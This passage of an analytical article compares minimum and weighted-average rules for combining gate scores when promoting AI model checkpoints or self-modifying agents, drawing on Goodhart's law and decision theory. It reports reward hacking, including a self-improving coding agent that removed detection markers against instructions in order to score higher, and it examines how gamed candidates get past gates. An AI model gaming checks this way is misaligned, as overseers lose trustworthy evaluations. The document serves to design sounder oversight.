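# Minimum or weighted average: combining gate scores in automated promotion decisions that may be gamed

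## Gates, scores and the decision to promote

In an automated promotion decision, a program decides whether a new version of something, called the candidate, replaces the old one or moves on to the next stage. The candidate may be a checkpoint of a language model (a saved copy of its parameters), a change to an AI agent's code or prompts, or one of several draft answers. A gate tests the candidate against a single criterion and produces a gate score from 0 (the candidate fails entirely) to 1 (it meets the criterion in full). When there are several gates, a formula called the aggregation rule combines their scores so that the program can make one decision. The two simplest rules are the weighted average and the minimum, which can lead to different decisions when a candidate's scores are very uneven. The choice between them matters most when the process that produces the candidates, such as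 a training procedure, a search or an agent, can find ways to raise a score without better meeting the criterion.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that may propose edits to its own prompts, tools and stored lessons. A separate program, which the agent cannot modify, accepts an edit only if it passes four checks. The edit must touch only permitted files. Performance must not fall by more than 0.03 on the held-in tasks, nor on a second, held-out set. The edited agent may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one. One candidate, a set of four lessons drawn from earlier runs, scored 0.944 on the held-in tasks against the current version's 0.927, and both versions scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks. The candidate cost 2.02 times as much to run, so the program rejected it. A weighted average of the four checks could have accepted it if the weight on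 cost were small enough. Ganesan adds that the gain of 0.017 was within noise, and that a human should decide whether such a gain justifies double the cost.

Three of those four checks compare the candidate with the version already in use. This is common where agents modify themselves. In the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), for example, a new version must score at least as high as the old one to be accepted. Other gates compare every candidate with a fixed standard. Scores from both kinds of gate can be combined in the same way, provided they are on the common scale.

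### Average, minimum and veto

Each gate i gives the candidate a score sᵢ and has a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted-average rule promotes the candidate if w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ reaches a threshold t. This rule is compensatory, because a high score on one gate can offset a low score on another. The weakest-link rule uses the minimum gate score instead of the average and promotes the candidate if that score reaches t. A conjunctive rule promotes a candidate only if it passes every gate separately.

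With one common threshold t, the weakest-link rule and the conjunctive rule make the same decision. The minimum is one of the scores and no score is below it, so the minimum is at least t exactly when every score is. If each gate has its own threshold tᵢ, the same argument applies to the margins sᵢ − tᵢ, so every gate passes exactly when the smallest margin is not negative. The rules are equivalent only for the yes-or-no decision, because the minimum also ranks the candidates that pass.

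A gate has a veto if a low enough score on it blocks the candidate whatever the other scores are. Every gate has a veto under the minimum. Under a weighted average, a gate with weight w has a veto only if 1 − w is less than the threshold t, because a candidate with a zero on that gate and perfect scores on the others averages 1 − w.

Suppose two candidates are scored on four equally weighted gates, with a promotion threshold of 0.70. One candidate is honest, meaning it does what the gates are meant to check. The other has gamed three of the gates and fails the fourth.

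| Candidate | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Gate 4 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.7475 | 0.72 |
| Gamed | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.765 | 0.10 |

The average rule promotes both candidates and ranks the gamed one higher, while the minimum rule promotes only the honest one. Under the average rule, the gamed candidate would have passed even with a score of zero on gate 4, because its other three scores alone bring the average to 0.74. But the honest candidate passes the minimum rule by only 0.02. If noise in the test had lowered its gate 3 score from 0.72 to 0.69, it would have failed the minimum rule but still passed the average rule with 0.74.

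### False promotion and false rejection

A false promotion accepts a candidate that does not actually meet the requirements, and a false rejection refuses one that does. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines formal counterparts to both errors for agents that update themselves. A gate is sound if it never approves an update that is not a real improvement, and complete if it never blocks one that is. The paper proves that no gate can be both sound and complete for every possible candidate if the gate is a program that always finishes with an answer.

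The proof constructs a candidate program that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore makes either a false promotion or a false rejection. This holds however the gate reaches its verdict, so the argument applies to averages, minimums and anything else a computer can calculate. Randomness does not help either, if the gate's chance of error must stay at or below one third on every input. Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting how long each test runs and how many proposals there are, but only with respect to the score from those limited tests, which may differ from true quality.

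This worst-case result rules out a perfect aggregation rule, but it does not show how often a given rule errs on the candidates seen in practice, or in which direction.

### Terms from machine learning

Much of the evidence on gamed scores comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying things and receiving a numerical reward. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose what to do. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which turns prompts into responses. A reward model is trained, usually on human preferences, to predict how good a response is. A judge model is a language model that assesses another model's output, often with a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria for a good response.

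In the set-up that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge takes the query, the response and one criterion, and returns true or false. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the fraction of criteria satisfied as the training reward. This fraction is a weighted average with equal weights, so a response that meets nine of ten criteria earns 0.9, whichever one it misses.

A system can also use such scores without training. In best-of-N selection, as *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes it, a fixed policy produces N responses, a judge scores each one, and the system selects the highest-scoring response. Although the policy learns nothing, a larger N gives more chances for a response that happens to fool the judge.

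### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

That pressure is the subject of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) traces the law to the early 1970s, when central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had tracked it reliably, and in most cases the relationship then broke down.

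Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, so the top scorers tend to be worse than their scores suggest.
- Extremal: pushing a measure to extreme values leads into territory where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: intervening to raise the measure changes or bypasses the link between measure and goal, as when training on a reward model that favours long answers yields longer answers but not better ones.
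- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the measure, knowing that decisions depend on it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes this division, arguing that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional one seems remote from what the original law was about. The second complaint has some merit, since regressional error affects any selection from noisy scores, even when nobody is gaming them. The category is still useful for promotion decisions, because noise unrelated to gaming is the main argument against letting the lowest score decide.

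The damage from selecting on a score depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the measure as the true goal plus an error and examine whether the two remain correlated among the top scorers. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation weakens extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If huge errors are much more common than that, and more common than equally extreme values of the goal, the correlation can turn negative, and stricter selection then does harm. A hack that lifts a worthless candidate to 0.99 resembles one of these rare, huge errors, although a scale that stops at 1 limits its size.

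Optimising an imperfect measure does not always end badly, either. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) computed policies for small simulated environments, using proxy rewards that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, true performance first rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. They call this pattern common but not universal.

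Reward hacking means raising the measured score by exploiting flaws in the measure instead of doing what the measure was meant to track. The standard example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and so shuts off its cameras. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells this example from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests each new version. The researchers set it to fix a fault in itself. The underlying model sometimes made up a tool call and its results without running the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the system insert special markers whenever a tool really ran, so markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a tool call. Over 150 iterations, one version scored 1.67 out of 2 without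 cheating. Another ranked above it with a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the detector had nothing to find and the fault remained. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' plain-language account, credits the discovery to the system's traceable record of every change.

### One quality measured repeatedly, or several requirements

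Arguments about the average and the minimum often go wrong because "several gate scores" can mean two quite different things.

The scores may be repeated measurements of one quality. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two judge models rate the same response against the same rubric, and the reward combines their ratings, with more weight for the more confident judge. An average suits such scores because independent errors partly cancel. If four gates measure the same quality with independent errors of equal size, their average has half the typical error of a single gate. The minimum keeps only the lowest reading, which, with four gates and normally distributed errors, is on average about one standard deviation below the truth. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) suggests combining several proxies for the same goal as a defence against Goodhart effects, for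 the same reason, but leaves the design of such a rule to future work.

The scores may instead measure different qualities, each of them necessary. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) illustrates the conjunctive rule with a person who considers only homes that meet a limit on rent and a limit on distance from work. A very low rent does not make up for a home being four hours away. A single change can also improve one quality and worsen another. In *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), one revision of an agent raised its accuracy from 82.40 to 92.13 but lowered its effectiveness to 84.16. The developers selected the next revision, which scored above 92 on both. Averaging the two scores would hide the fall in effectiveness, which was not a measurement error that averaging could cancel.

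Many sets of gates combine overlapping measurements of one thing with separate requirements. In Ganesan's system, the held-in and held-out tasks are nearly two measurements of how well the agent performs, although the held-out set also guards against edits that help only on familiar tasks. Cost and compliance with the file policy are separate requirements.

The interpretation of the gamed candidate's scores, 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.10, depends on what the gates measure. If all four gates judge the same quality, the 0.10 is ambiguous, because gate 4 may have malfunctioned or may be the only gate that the candidate failed to fool. Neither the average nor the minimum can distinguish between these explanations. If the gates check separate requirements, such as correctness, security, honesty in reporting and cost, and a candidate must meet all four, this ambiguity does not arise, and near-perfect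 scores on three gates are no evidence about the one it failed. The running example assumes separate requirements.

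## The case for letting the lowest score decide

If each gate checks a separate requirement and a candidate must meet all of them, the lowest score is the natural basis for the decision. The scoring rule also affects incentives, because the process that produces candidates puts effort where it raises the final score most. Under a weighted average, that is whichever gate adds the most weighted score for the effort, while under the minimum it is the gate with the lowest score.

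### Where each rule directs effort

Under a weighted average, raising a given gate's score by 0.1 adds the same amount to the total, regardless of that gate's starting score or the scores on other gates. Effort therefore goes first to the scores that are easiest to raise. If the minimum is used instead, the combined score rises only when the lowest gate score does.

Suppose there are three equally weighted gates, and an optimiser has 2 units of effort to raise their scores. Raising a score from 0 to 1 takes 1 unit on the first gate, 1 on the second and 8 on the third, and partial rises take proportionally less. Under the average, a unit of effort adds 1/3 to the combined score on either of the first two gates and 1/24 on the third, so the optimiser raises the first two scores to 1 and leaves the third at 0. Under the minimum, it has to raise all three together. Raising every score to m takes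 m + m + 8m = 10m units, so 2 units raise each score to 0.2, with 1.6 of those units going to the third gate.

Balancing the scores this way lowers the two easy gates from 1 to 0.2 and the average from 0.67 to 0.2. If the third requirement is merely desirable, the minimum rule has made the candidate waste most of the budget on it. If it is indispensable, a candidate with 1, 1 and 0 is worthless, though one with 0.2 on every gate may be little better. The comparison is more useful when the budget is large enough for promotion. At a threshold of 0.70, a candidate can pass the average rule with 2.8 units by scoring 1, 1 and 0.1. Passing the minimum rule requires 0.70 on every gate, which takes 7 units.

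Assuming that scores rise in proportion to effort exaggerates the difference, because early improvements often take less effort than late ones. If each score instead grows with the square root of effort, and a full score on each gate takes as much effort as before, the third gate no longer stays at zero under the average. But 2 units of effort still raise it only to 0.12, against 0.97 on each of the others. Under the minimum, all three reach 0.45.

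Economists call this the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks and whose pay rises linearly with measured performance on each. The worker adds effort to a task until the extra pay no longer outweighs the extra strain. If only total effort tires the worker, a task that pays slightly less per unit of effort than another gets no effort. One of the paper's examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which opponents feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

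Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports this account of the problem better than it supports letting the lowest score decide. They analyse linear pay, which excludes paying on the worst result. Their own remedies include weaker incentives on easily measured tasks and giving different tasks to different workers.

Better weights might also fix the average. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, call a rule monotone if higher scores never lead to a worse outcome and there is always some score whose increase helps. They proved that whenever a monotone rule makes a certain division of effort optimal, a weighted sum with suitable weights does too, and that an efficient algorithm can find those weights. The minimum does not quite meet their definition, because raising one of two tied lowest scores changes nothing, but their argument still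 holds if spare effort can raise the tied scores together.

In the three-gate example, the suitable weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, in proportion to the effort each gate takes per point of score. But Kleinberg and Raghavan count a division of effort as induced even though other divisions may be equally good responses. With these weights, every way of using the full 2 units of effort gives a total of 0.2, whether the scores are 0.2 on each gate or 1, 1 and 0. The designer also has to know how much effort each gate takes. The table shows the resulting scores if the designer sets the weights for 8 units per point on the third gate and the true figure is slightly higher or lower.

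| True cost of gate 3 | Average with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0, 0, 0.29 | 0.22 on each |
| 8 | Any full use of the budget is equally good | 0.20 on each |
| 9 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.18 on each |

If the designer slightly misjudges how hard it is to raise a score, the result under a weighted average can shift from one extreme to the other, while the result under the minimum barely changes. Diminishing returns to effort would reduce that shift, but the designer would still need to know how effort affects scores.

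Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, studied a job with two tasks where only the worker knows which is easier. They proved that no openly announced linear scheme gets both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks, even if the employer offers a menu of schemes. Their remedy is to leave the worker unsure which task will count more. In one variant, the employer chooses between two pay formulas after seeing the results, and each formula gives more weight to a different task. If the smaller weight is zero and the employer picks the cheaper formula, pay depends only on the worse result, which is the weakest-link rule. Ederer and colleagues point out that the more a worker concentrates on the favoured task under this variant, the less likely that task is to earn the higher rate.

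They also found that uncertain pay does worse than an open scheme when the employer has too little need for balanced effort. This is consistent with an earlier model by MacDonald and Marx (2001), which they summarise. In that model, each task either succeeds or fails, and the more the employer needs both to succeed, the more the best pay scheme rewards joint success. Likewise, using the minimum is worth its drawbacks when a shortfall on one gate spoils the value of the rest.

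### The chance of fooling every gate

A second argument concerns errors in the scores. Each score is the true quality plus an error, sᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ. If all the gates measure the same quality q, the minimum is q plus the lowest error, so it overstates quality only if every score does. The average overstates quality whenever the errors add up to more than zero, which a single large positive error can cause.

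Suppose a candidate's true quality is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.70. Each of four gates independently has a 10% chance of giving it a perfect 1 by mistake, and otherwise gives it 0.5. Two mistakes raise the average to 0.75, so the average rule promotes the candidate whenever at least two gates err, which happens 5.2% of the time. The minimum rule promotes it only if all four err, which happens 0.01% of the time.

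This multiplication does not hold when each gate checks a different requirement and a candidate fails only one of them. That candidate has to fool only one gate, and its chance of doing so is 10% however many other gates there are. The minimum still does better than the average, which could promote the candidate even if every gate scored it correctly. But to get the multiplied protection for a requirement such as security, a designer needs several independent gates that check security.

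Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, states an upper bound on gaming by personal AI agents that claim to have completed their tasks. Several channels check each claim, which might include a log of tool calls and a program that tests the result. Channel k detects a false claim with probability dₖ, independently of the others, and one detection is enough to reject the claim. A false claim therefore survives all K channels with probability (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − d_K). Su concludes that the gaming rate, the share of claimed successes that are false, cannot exceed this product. If every channel has the same detection probability d, the bound is (1 − d)^K. Three channels that each catch 70% of false claims would together miss 2.7% of them.

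The argument does not fully support the conclusion, because the product is only the chance that a given false claim gets through. The share of accepted claims that are false also depends on how many false claims there were to begin with. If nine candidates in ten are bad and all the good ones pass, almost a fifth of those promoted will be bad even with three such channels. Su assumes that detection makes a false claim unprofitable, which should discourage such claims, but a search that generates thousands of variants may lose nothing when a gate rejects one.

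Su's simulation gives the bound little support either. Replacing a review based on several metrics with a single success metric raised the gaming rate only from 0.115 to 0.117, while removing verification raised it to 0.137. The bound also assumes the gates are independent. This assumption fails when gates share a blind spot, and Su asks developers to report where it fails.

### When every part is necessary

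Some qualities are worth little without others. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, call two qualities serially dependent if failure on one undermines the meaning of the other. A false statement is wrong even if it is coherent, and a suggestion for committing a crime is unsafe even if it is helpful. They describe a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. Its average of 0.79 looks respectable despite the low factuality score, whereas taking the minimum gives 0.41.

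The argument is exact if each score is the probability that a response meets one requirement. A response that meets all four must meet the least likely one, so the chance of meeting all four is at most 0.41. It is at least 0.16, because the chances of failing each requirement add up to 0.84. The average is far above this range. If failures are independent, even the minimum overstates the chance, which is then the product of the four scores, about 0.32. Many gate scores are not probabilities, though. A judge model's 0.41 for factuality may mean that a response is partly right, in which case the calculation does not apply directly.

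Gilda and Gilda also reranked 54 models on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard from Stanford University that covers ten tests. The top five models by average and the top five by minimum did not overlap. This is good evidence that the choice of rule matters, but weak evidence for using the minimum. By Gilda and Gilda's own criterion, most of these tests are not serially dependent, since a poor translation does not spoil a correct answer in mathematics. Translation scores were also very low, around 0.26 on a metric that counts word overlap with a reference translation, so the ranking by minimum may depend heavily on that one test.

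They anticipate the objection that a model which excels at nine things out of ten would be judged only by its score on the tenth. They reply that the minimum is the most cautious of a range of rules and that evaluators should declare which rule they use. They defend the minimum as the default for safety-critical uses, where overestimating reliability does more harm than underestimating it.

A designer can instead keep the average and raise the threshold until no gate can fail badly. Let a gate have weight w and score s, and let every other gate score 1. The average is then (1 − w) + ws, which reaches the threshold t only if

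s ≥ 1 − (1 − t)/w.

With a weighted average, perfect scores on the other gates can make up for a low score on one gate, down to some minimum. That gate has a veto only if the minimum is above zero. With equal weights, this requires a promotion threshold above 0.75 for four gates, 0.90 for ten and 0.95 for twenty.

To guarantee at least 0.70 on each of four equally weighted gates, rather than just block a zero, a program that averages scores would need a threshold of 1 − 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.925. It would then reject the honest candidate from the running example, whose average is 0.7475, and even a candidate with 0.90 on every gate. The minimum rule guarantees the same floor with a threshold of 0.70 and promotes both.

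### Qualities without a gate

Letting the lowest score decide protects only the qualities that some gate measures. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems and argue that an optimised system will neglect qualities that its evaluation leaves out. In their model, the system divides limited resources among the qualities. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far its behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designer's real goal, and any value above zero produces some neglect. They present the result as independent of the form of the evaluation, but their proof assumes that the system maximises a weighted sum, so it does not directly cover a minimum. The reasoning still applies, because effort on a quality without a gate cannot raise the lowest gate score.

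Wang and Huang expect this gap to widen as agents acquire tools. In their model, each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools bring at least 55 qualities and twenty bring at least 210. Unless the resources for evaluation grow as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities evaluated shrinks towards zero. This result depends largely on their assumption that each quality takes some minimum amount of resources to evaluate separately, but one end-to-end test of whether the task came out right can catch faults in many interactions at once.

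Strong incentives on the measured qualities can make the neglect worse. In another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a homeowner hires a contractor and can check whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. A fixed wage then works better than any bonus for punctuality, because even a small bonus leads the contractor to put all their effort into meeting the deadline. The fixed wage works only if contractors will do some careful work without a bonus. An optimiser has no such tendency unless earlier training instilled it, so a designer can rarely just drop the gates.

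The objection is sound, but it applies to the average as well. The minimum has an advantage once someone notices the neglected quality and builds a gate for it, because the new gate can immediately block a promotion on its own. In an average of eleven equally weighted gates, it could do so only if the threshold were above 0.909.

### A lowest gate that is easy to fool

Under the minimum, all the pressure to improve falls on the lowest-scoring gate, which may be easier to fake than to satisfy. In the earlier example, the three gates take 1, 1 and 8 units of effort to complete. If the optimiser can also fake a full score on the third gate with 2 units, and has only 2 units in total, the minimum leads it to score 0.5 on all three gates, and the third score is entirely fake. Under the equally weighted average, it still gains more by completing the first two gates than by faking the third. The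 scores stay at 1, 1 and 0, all genuine, so the average produces a better candidate here and accurately records its weakness on the third gate.

This result is awkward for the minimum, and the best reply is that the third gate needs repair. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how much the choice of rule can achieve without such repair. In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both scores, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score alone. Cheating raises the test score fastest and copying raises the homework score fastest, but an hour split evenly between them adds only 1.5 to each, so a student who needs both scores does better to study. An equally weighted average also rewards studying most in this case.

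If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, an hour split between them would add 2.5 points to each score, and no monotone rule could get the student to study. Requiring a pass on every gate therefore helps most when honest work raises several scores together and each trick raises only one. This also suggests that reviewers with limited time should manually check any sudden rise in the score that used to be lowest. Experiments are needed to measure how often training leads to gaming instead of honest improvement.

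### Gates in sequence

Organisations often apply a conjunctive rule as a pipeline, in which a candidate that passes one gate never faces it again. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Strategic Screening*, show that a candidate that can change between gates may pass all of them without satisfying them all at once. In their model, a candidate is a point whose coordinates are its features, and each gate is a straight boundary with a passing side. The effort of moving equals the distance covered. Moving changes only what the gates measure, not the candidate's true quality.

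In their example, the candidate starts at (0, 0). The first gate requires 4y − 3x ≥ 1, and the second requires x ≥ 1. The nearest point that satisfies both is (1, 1), at a distance of √2 (about 1.41). In a pipeline, the candidate can move up to (0, 0.25), pass the first gate, then move across to (1, 0.25) and pass the second, for a total distance of 1.25. At that point 4y − 3x is −2, so the candidate fails the first gate badly. Cohen and colleagues call this a zig-zag strategy. The difference in distance is small here, but they prove that it has no upper limit. For some pairs of gates, the candidate must move a thousand times as far to satisfy both at once as to pass them in turn.

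A language model follows a similar path if it passes a safety test, is then trained further to pass a capability test, and is deployed without a second safety test. Zig-zagging gives no advantage if increasing any feature never turns a pass into a fail. Gates for thoroughness and running cost lack that property, because extra checking improves thoroughness but raises running cost.

The simple remedy is to freeze the candidate and run every gate on the same version, because a minimum over scores from different versions does not describe any single candidate. If repeating the early gates is impractical, the designer can tighten every threshold by the greatest distance a candidate could move. Cohen and colleagues prove that no unqualified candidate then gets through, whether it faces the gates together or in sequence. The sequence becomes the better arrangement, because the tighter thresholds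 force some qualified candidates to move as well, and passing the gates one at a time can take them less effort. The proof assumes straight boundaries and a known limit on how far a candidate can move, and designers seldom know that limit for a training procedure.

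## The case for letting strengths offset weaknesses

Letting the lowest score decide suits gates that check something essential, but many gates check things that are only desirable. Ganesan's program rejected a revised agent because it cost twice as much to run. Few developers would always refuse such an increase, however much performance improved, and a rule that allows offsetting can specify how much extra cost they would accept for a given gain.

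Decision analysis, the study of how to make complicated choices systematically, starts from such exchange rates. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Keeney and Raiffa (1976) ask how much of one objective a decision maker would give up to gain a fixed amount of another. Choosing by the lowest score also implies an exchange rate, often an absurd one, because no gain in the other scores can make up for even a small drop in the lowest.

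### The price of refusing trade-offs

Suppose someone scores flats on commute and rent. The commute score falls from 1 for no journey to 0 for 60 minutes each way, and the rent score falls from 1 for no rent to 0 for £2,000 a month.

| Flat | Commute | Rent | Commute score | Rent score | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 min | £950 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| B | 31 min | £400 | 0.483 | 0.800 | 0.483 |
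| C | 30 min | £1,100 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| D | 5 min | £1,101 | 0.917 | 0.4495 | 0.4495 |

Someone who chooses by the minimum score takes A over B, paying £550 a month to save one minute per journey. At 40 journeys a month, that is £825 for each hour saved. The same person takes C over D, refusing to pay £1 a month to save almost 17 hours. Nobody values time in both ways. An equally weighted average favours B and D.

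Fixed limits cause a similar problem. Expert Choice's *Screening* (2019), a help page for decision software, warns that a $100 cap on cost could eliminate a $101 option that is far better than every cheaper option. It recommends screening only for hard requirements, such as technical feasibility.

### When adding scores is justified

Keeney and Raiffa's multi-attribute value theory sets out when a sum can represent someone's preferences. The total value of an option is

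v = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ),

where xᵢ is the option's performance on criterion i, vᵢ converts that performance into a value from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With three or more criteria, as Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain, such a function exists if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. This means that trade-offs within any group of criteria do not depend on the levels of the others. If a developer prefers a more accurate agent to a faster one when both are cheap to run, she must still prefer it when both are equally expensive.

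The minimum breaks this condition because a score that two agents share can change how they compare. One agent might score 0.8 for accuracy and 0.6 for speed, while another scores 0.7 and 0.9. They tie at 0.3 if both score 0.3 on cost, but the second agent wins by 0.7 to 0.6 if both score 0.9 on cost.

This objection to the minimum does not apply where preferences on one criterion depend on scores on another. A developer who will never release an agent that leaks passwords has no reason to care how fast such an agent runs. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for UK officials from the Department for Communities and Local Government, gives the example of a trifle, whose appeal depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge as well as the amount of each. Its test for such dependence is whether someone could score the options on each criterion without knowing their scores on the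 others.

Even when the criteria pass this test, the theory does not justify averaging whatever numbers the gates produce. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, describe a person who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. Adding up garments cannot reproduce those preferences, but adding up their values can if the fourth pair of trousers is worth less than the first.

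Bouyssou and Pirlot also point out that any additive value function has a multiplicative equivalent, because the exponential of a sum is a product and taking it preserves the ranking. This matters when gate scores are independent probabilities of meeting separate requirements, because a candidate's chance of meeting them all is then the product of its scores. In the running example with four gates, this chance is 0.31 for the honest candidate and 0.10 for the gamed one. Its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the scores, so preferences based on it satisfy preferential independence as long as no score is zero. Averaging the scores themselves, however, ranks the gamed candidate first.

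A weighted sum of ordinary scores also requires what Smith and Dyer call difference independence, which means that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. In their example, the value of a life depends on health multiplied by the square root of its length, so better health is worth more in a longer life. A person asked for the midpoint between health levels of 0.2 and 1 would naturally say 0.6, but the correct midpoint for the additive version of this value function is 0.447. A sum built from the natural answers can therefore rank lives wrongly. Smith and Dyer observe that analysts routinely build sums this way without mentioning the assumption.

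### Weights for real ranges

A weight has meaning only relative to the range of performance it covers. Most analysts therefore use swing weighting, asking how much a move from the bottom to the top of one scale is worth compared with the same move on another. The Department for Communities and Local Government illustrates this with a shortlist of cars. Price deserves little weight if the cars differ by only £200, however much the buyer cares about money in general, but it probably deserves more if they differ by £2,000.

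The manual's main example is a family choosing among seven toasters. The family divides 100 points among six criteria, giving 30 to the £12 range in price, 25 to an adjustable slot, 15 each to a warming rack and even toasting, 10 to drawbacks and 5 to a reheat setting. The father cares most about even toasting, but it gets only 15 points because the family has already dropped every toaster that did it badly. The winner scores 70 out of 100 despite having the most drawbacks and no warming rack.

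If the family had used the minimum, all seven toasters would have tied at zero, because each is the worst, or joint worst, on at least one criterion. This is partly due to the family's scale, which gave the worst toaster on each criterion a zero even if it was perfectly acceptable. But the manual also concludes more generally that methods without trade-offs are not very effective at separating real options.

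Designers can easily apply a swing weight to the wrong scale. Suppose recent candidates score between 0.40 and 0.90 on quality and between 0.95 and 0.99 on security, and the designer judges the full swing in quality to be worth five times the full swing in security. A whole point of quality is then worth 5/0.50 = 10 units and a whole point of security 1/0.04 = 25, so the correct weights on the original scores are 2/7 and 5/7. A careless designer might instead take 5/6 and 1/6 straight from the five-to-one judgment and apply them to the original scores.

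| Weights on quality and security | Honest candidate (0.75, 0.96) | Gamed candidate (0.99, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Careless: 5/6 and 1/6 | 0.785 | 0.842 |
| Corrected for range: 2/7 and 5/7 | 0.900 | 0.354 |

With the correct weights, the average rejects the gamed candidate by a comfortable margin, so some of the failures that critics attribute to averaging are caused by poor weights. Even good weights cannot protect every gate, though, because at a promotion threshold of 0.70, at most three gates can each have enough weight to block promotion alone.

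### Improvements that count for nothing

A candidate with scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 has the same minimum as one with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. In decision analysis, the first candidate dominates the second because it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. An equally weighted average gives them 0.77 and 0.50. Under the minimum, an agent that accepts only changes that raise its score would reject an improvement from 0.5 to 0.9 on two gates. The minimum also ranks 0.51 on all three gates above 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Comparing second-lowest scores would break the tie but would not change this ranking.

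This loss is greatest when a program has to pick the best of several candidates or compare a new version with the current one. If it only has to apply a fixed threshold of 0.70, both candidates fail because each has a score of 0.5, and their other scores don't affect the result under a conjunctive rule.

### What noise does to each rule

Honest scores also vary by chance. Suppose a candidate is equally good on four gates, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of the four scores is then unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the minimum is typically about 0.10 too low and varies more. Adding gates makes the average more precise but lowers the minimum further.

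| Number of gates | Standard deviation of the average | Typical shortfall of the minimum | Standard deviation of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

If the candidate's true score is 0.75 on all four gates and the threshold is 0.70, it fails the average rule 16% of the time and the minimum rule 77% of the time. (How often real gates refuse good candidates is a separate, empirical matter.)

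Lowering the threshold for the minimum by 0.10 cuts the failure rate to 24%, but how far noise pulls down the minimum depends on how even the true scores are. A candidate whose true scores are all 0.70 gets a minimum of about 0.60 on average. One with 0.70 on a single gate and 0.95 on the other three gets about 0.69, because the weak gate nearly always has the lowest measured score. Noise therefore penalizes balanced candidates the most, although rewarding balance is a main reason for using the minimum. The lower threshold also promotes a candidate with true scores of 0.62, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95 more than half the time.

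The average is an unbiased estimate of the mean true score, but that mean may not be what the designer needs to know. For the candidate with one 0.70 and three 0.95s, it is about 0.89, well above the weakest quality. If every requirement is necessary, it is better to run each gate several times, average each gate's readings and take the minimum of those averages. Four independent runs per gate reduce the typical shortfall from 0.10 to 0.05 but require four times as much testing.

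### Evidence from simple prediction formulas

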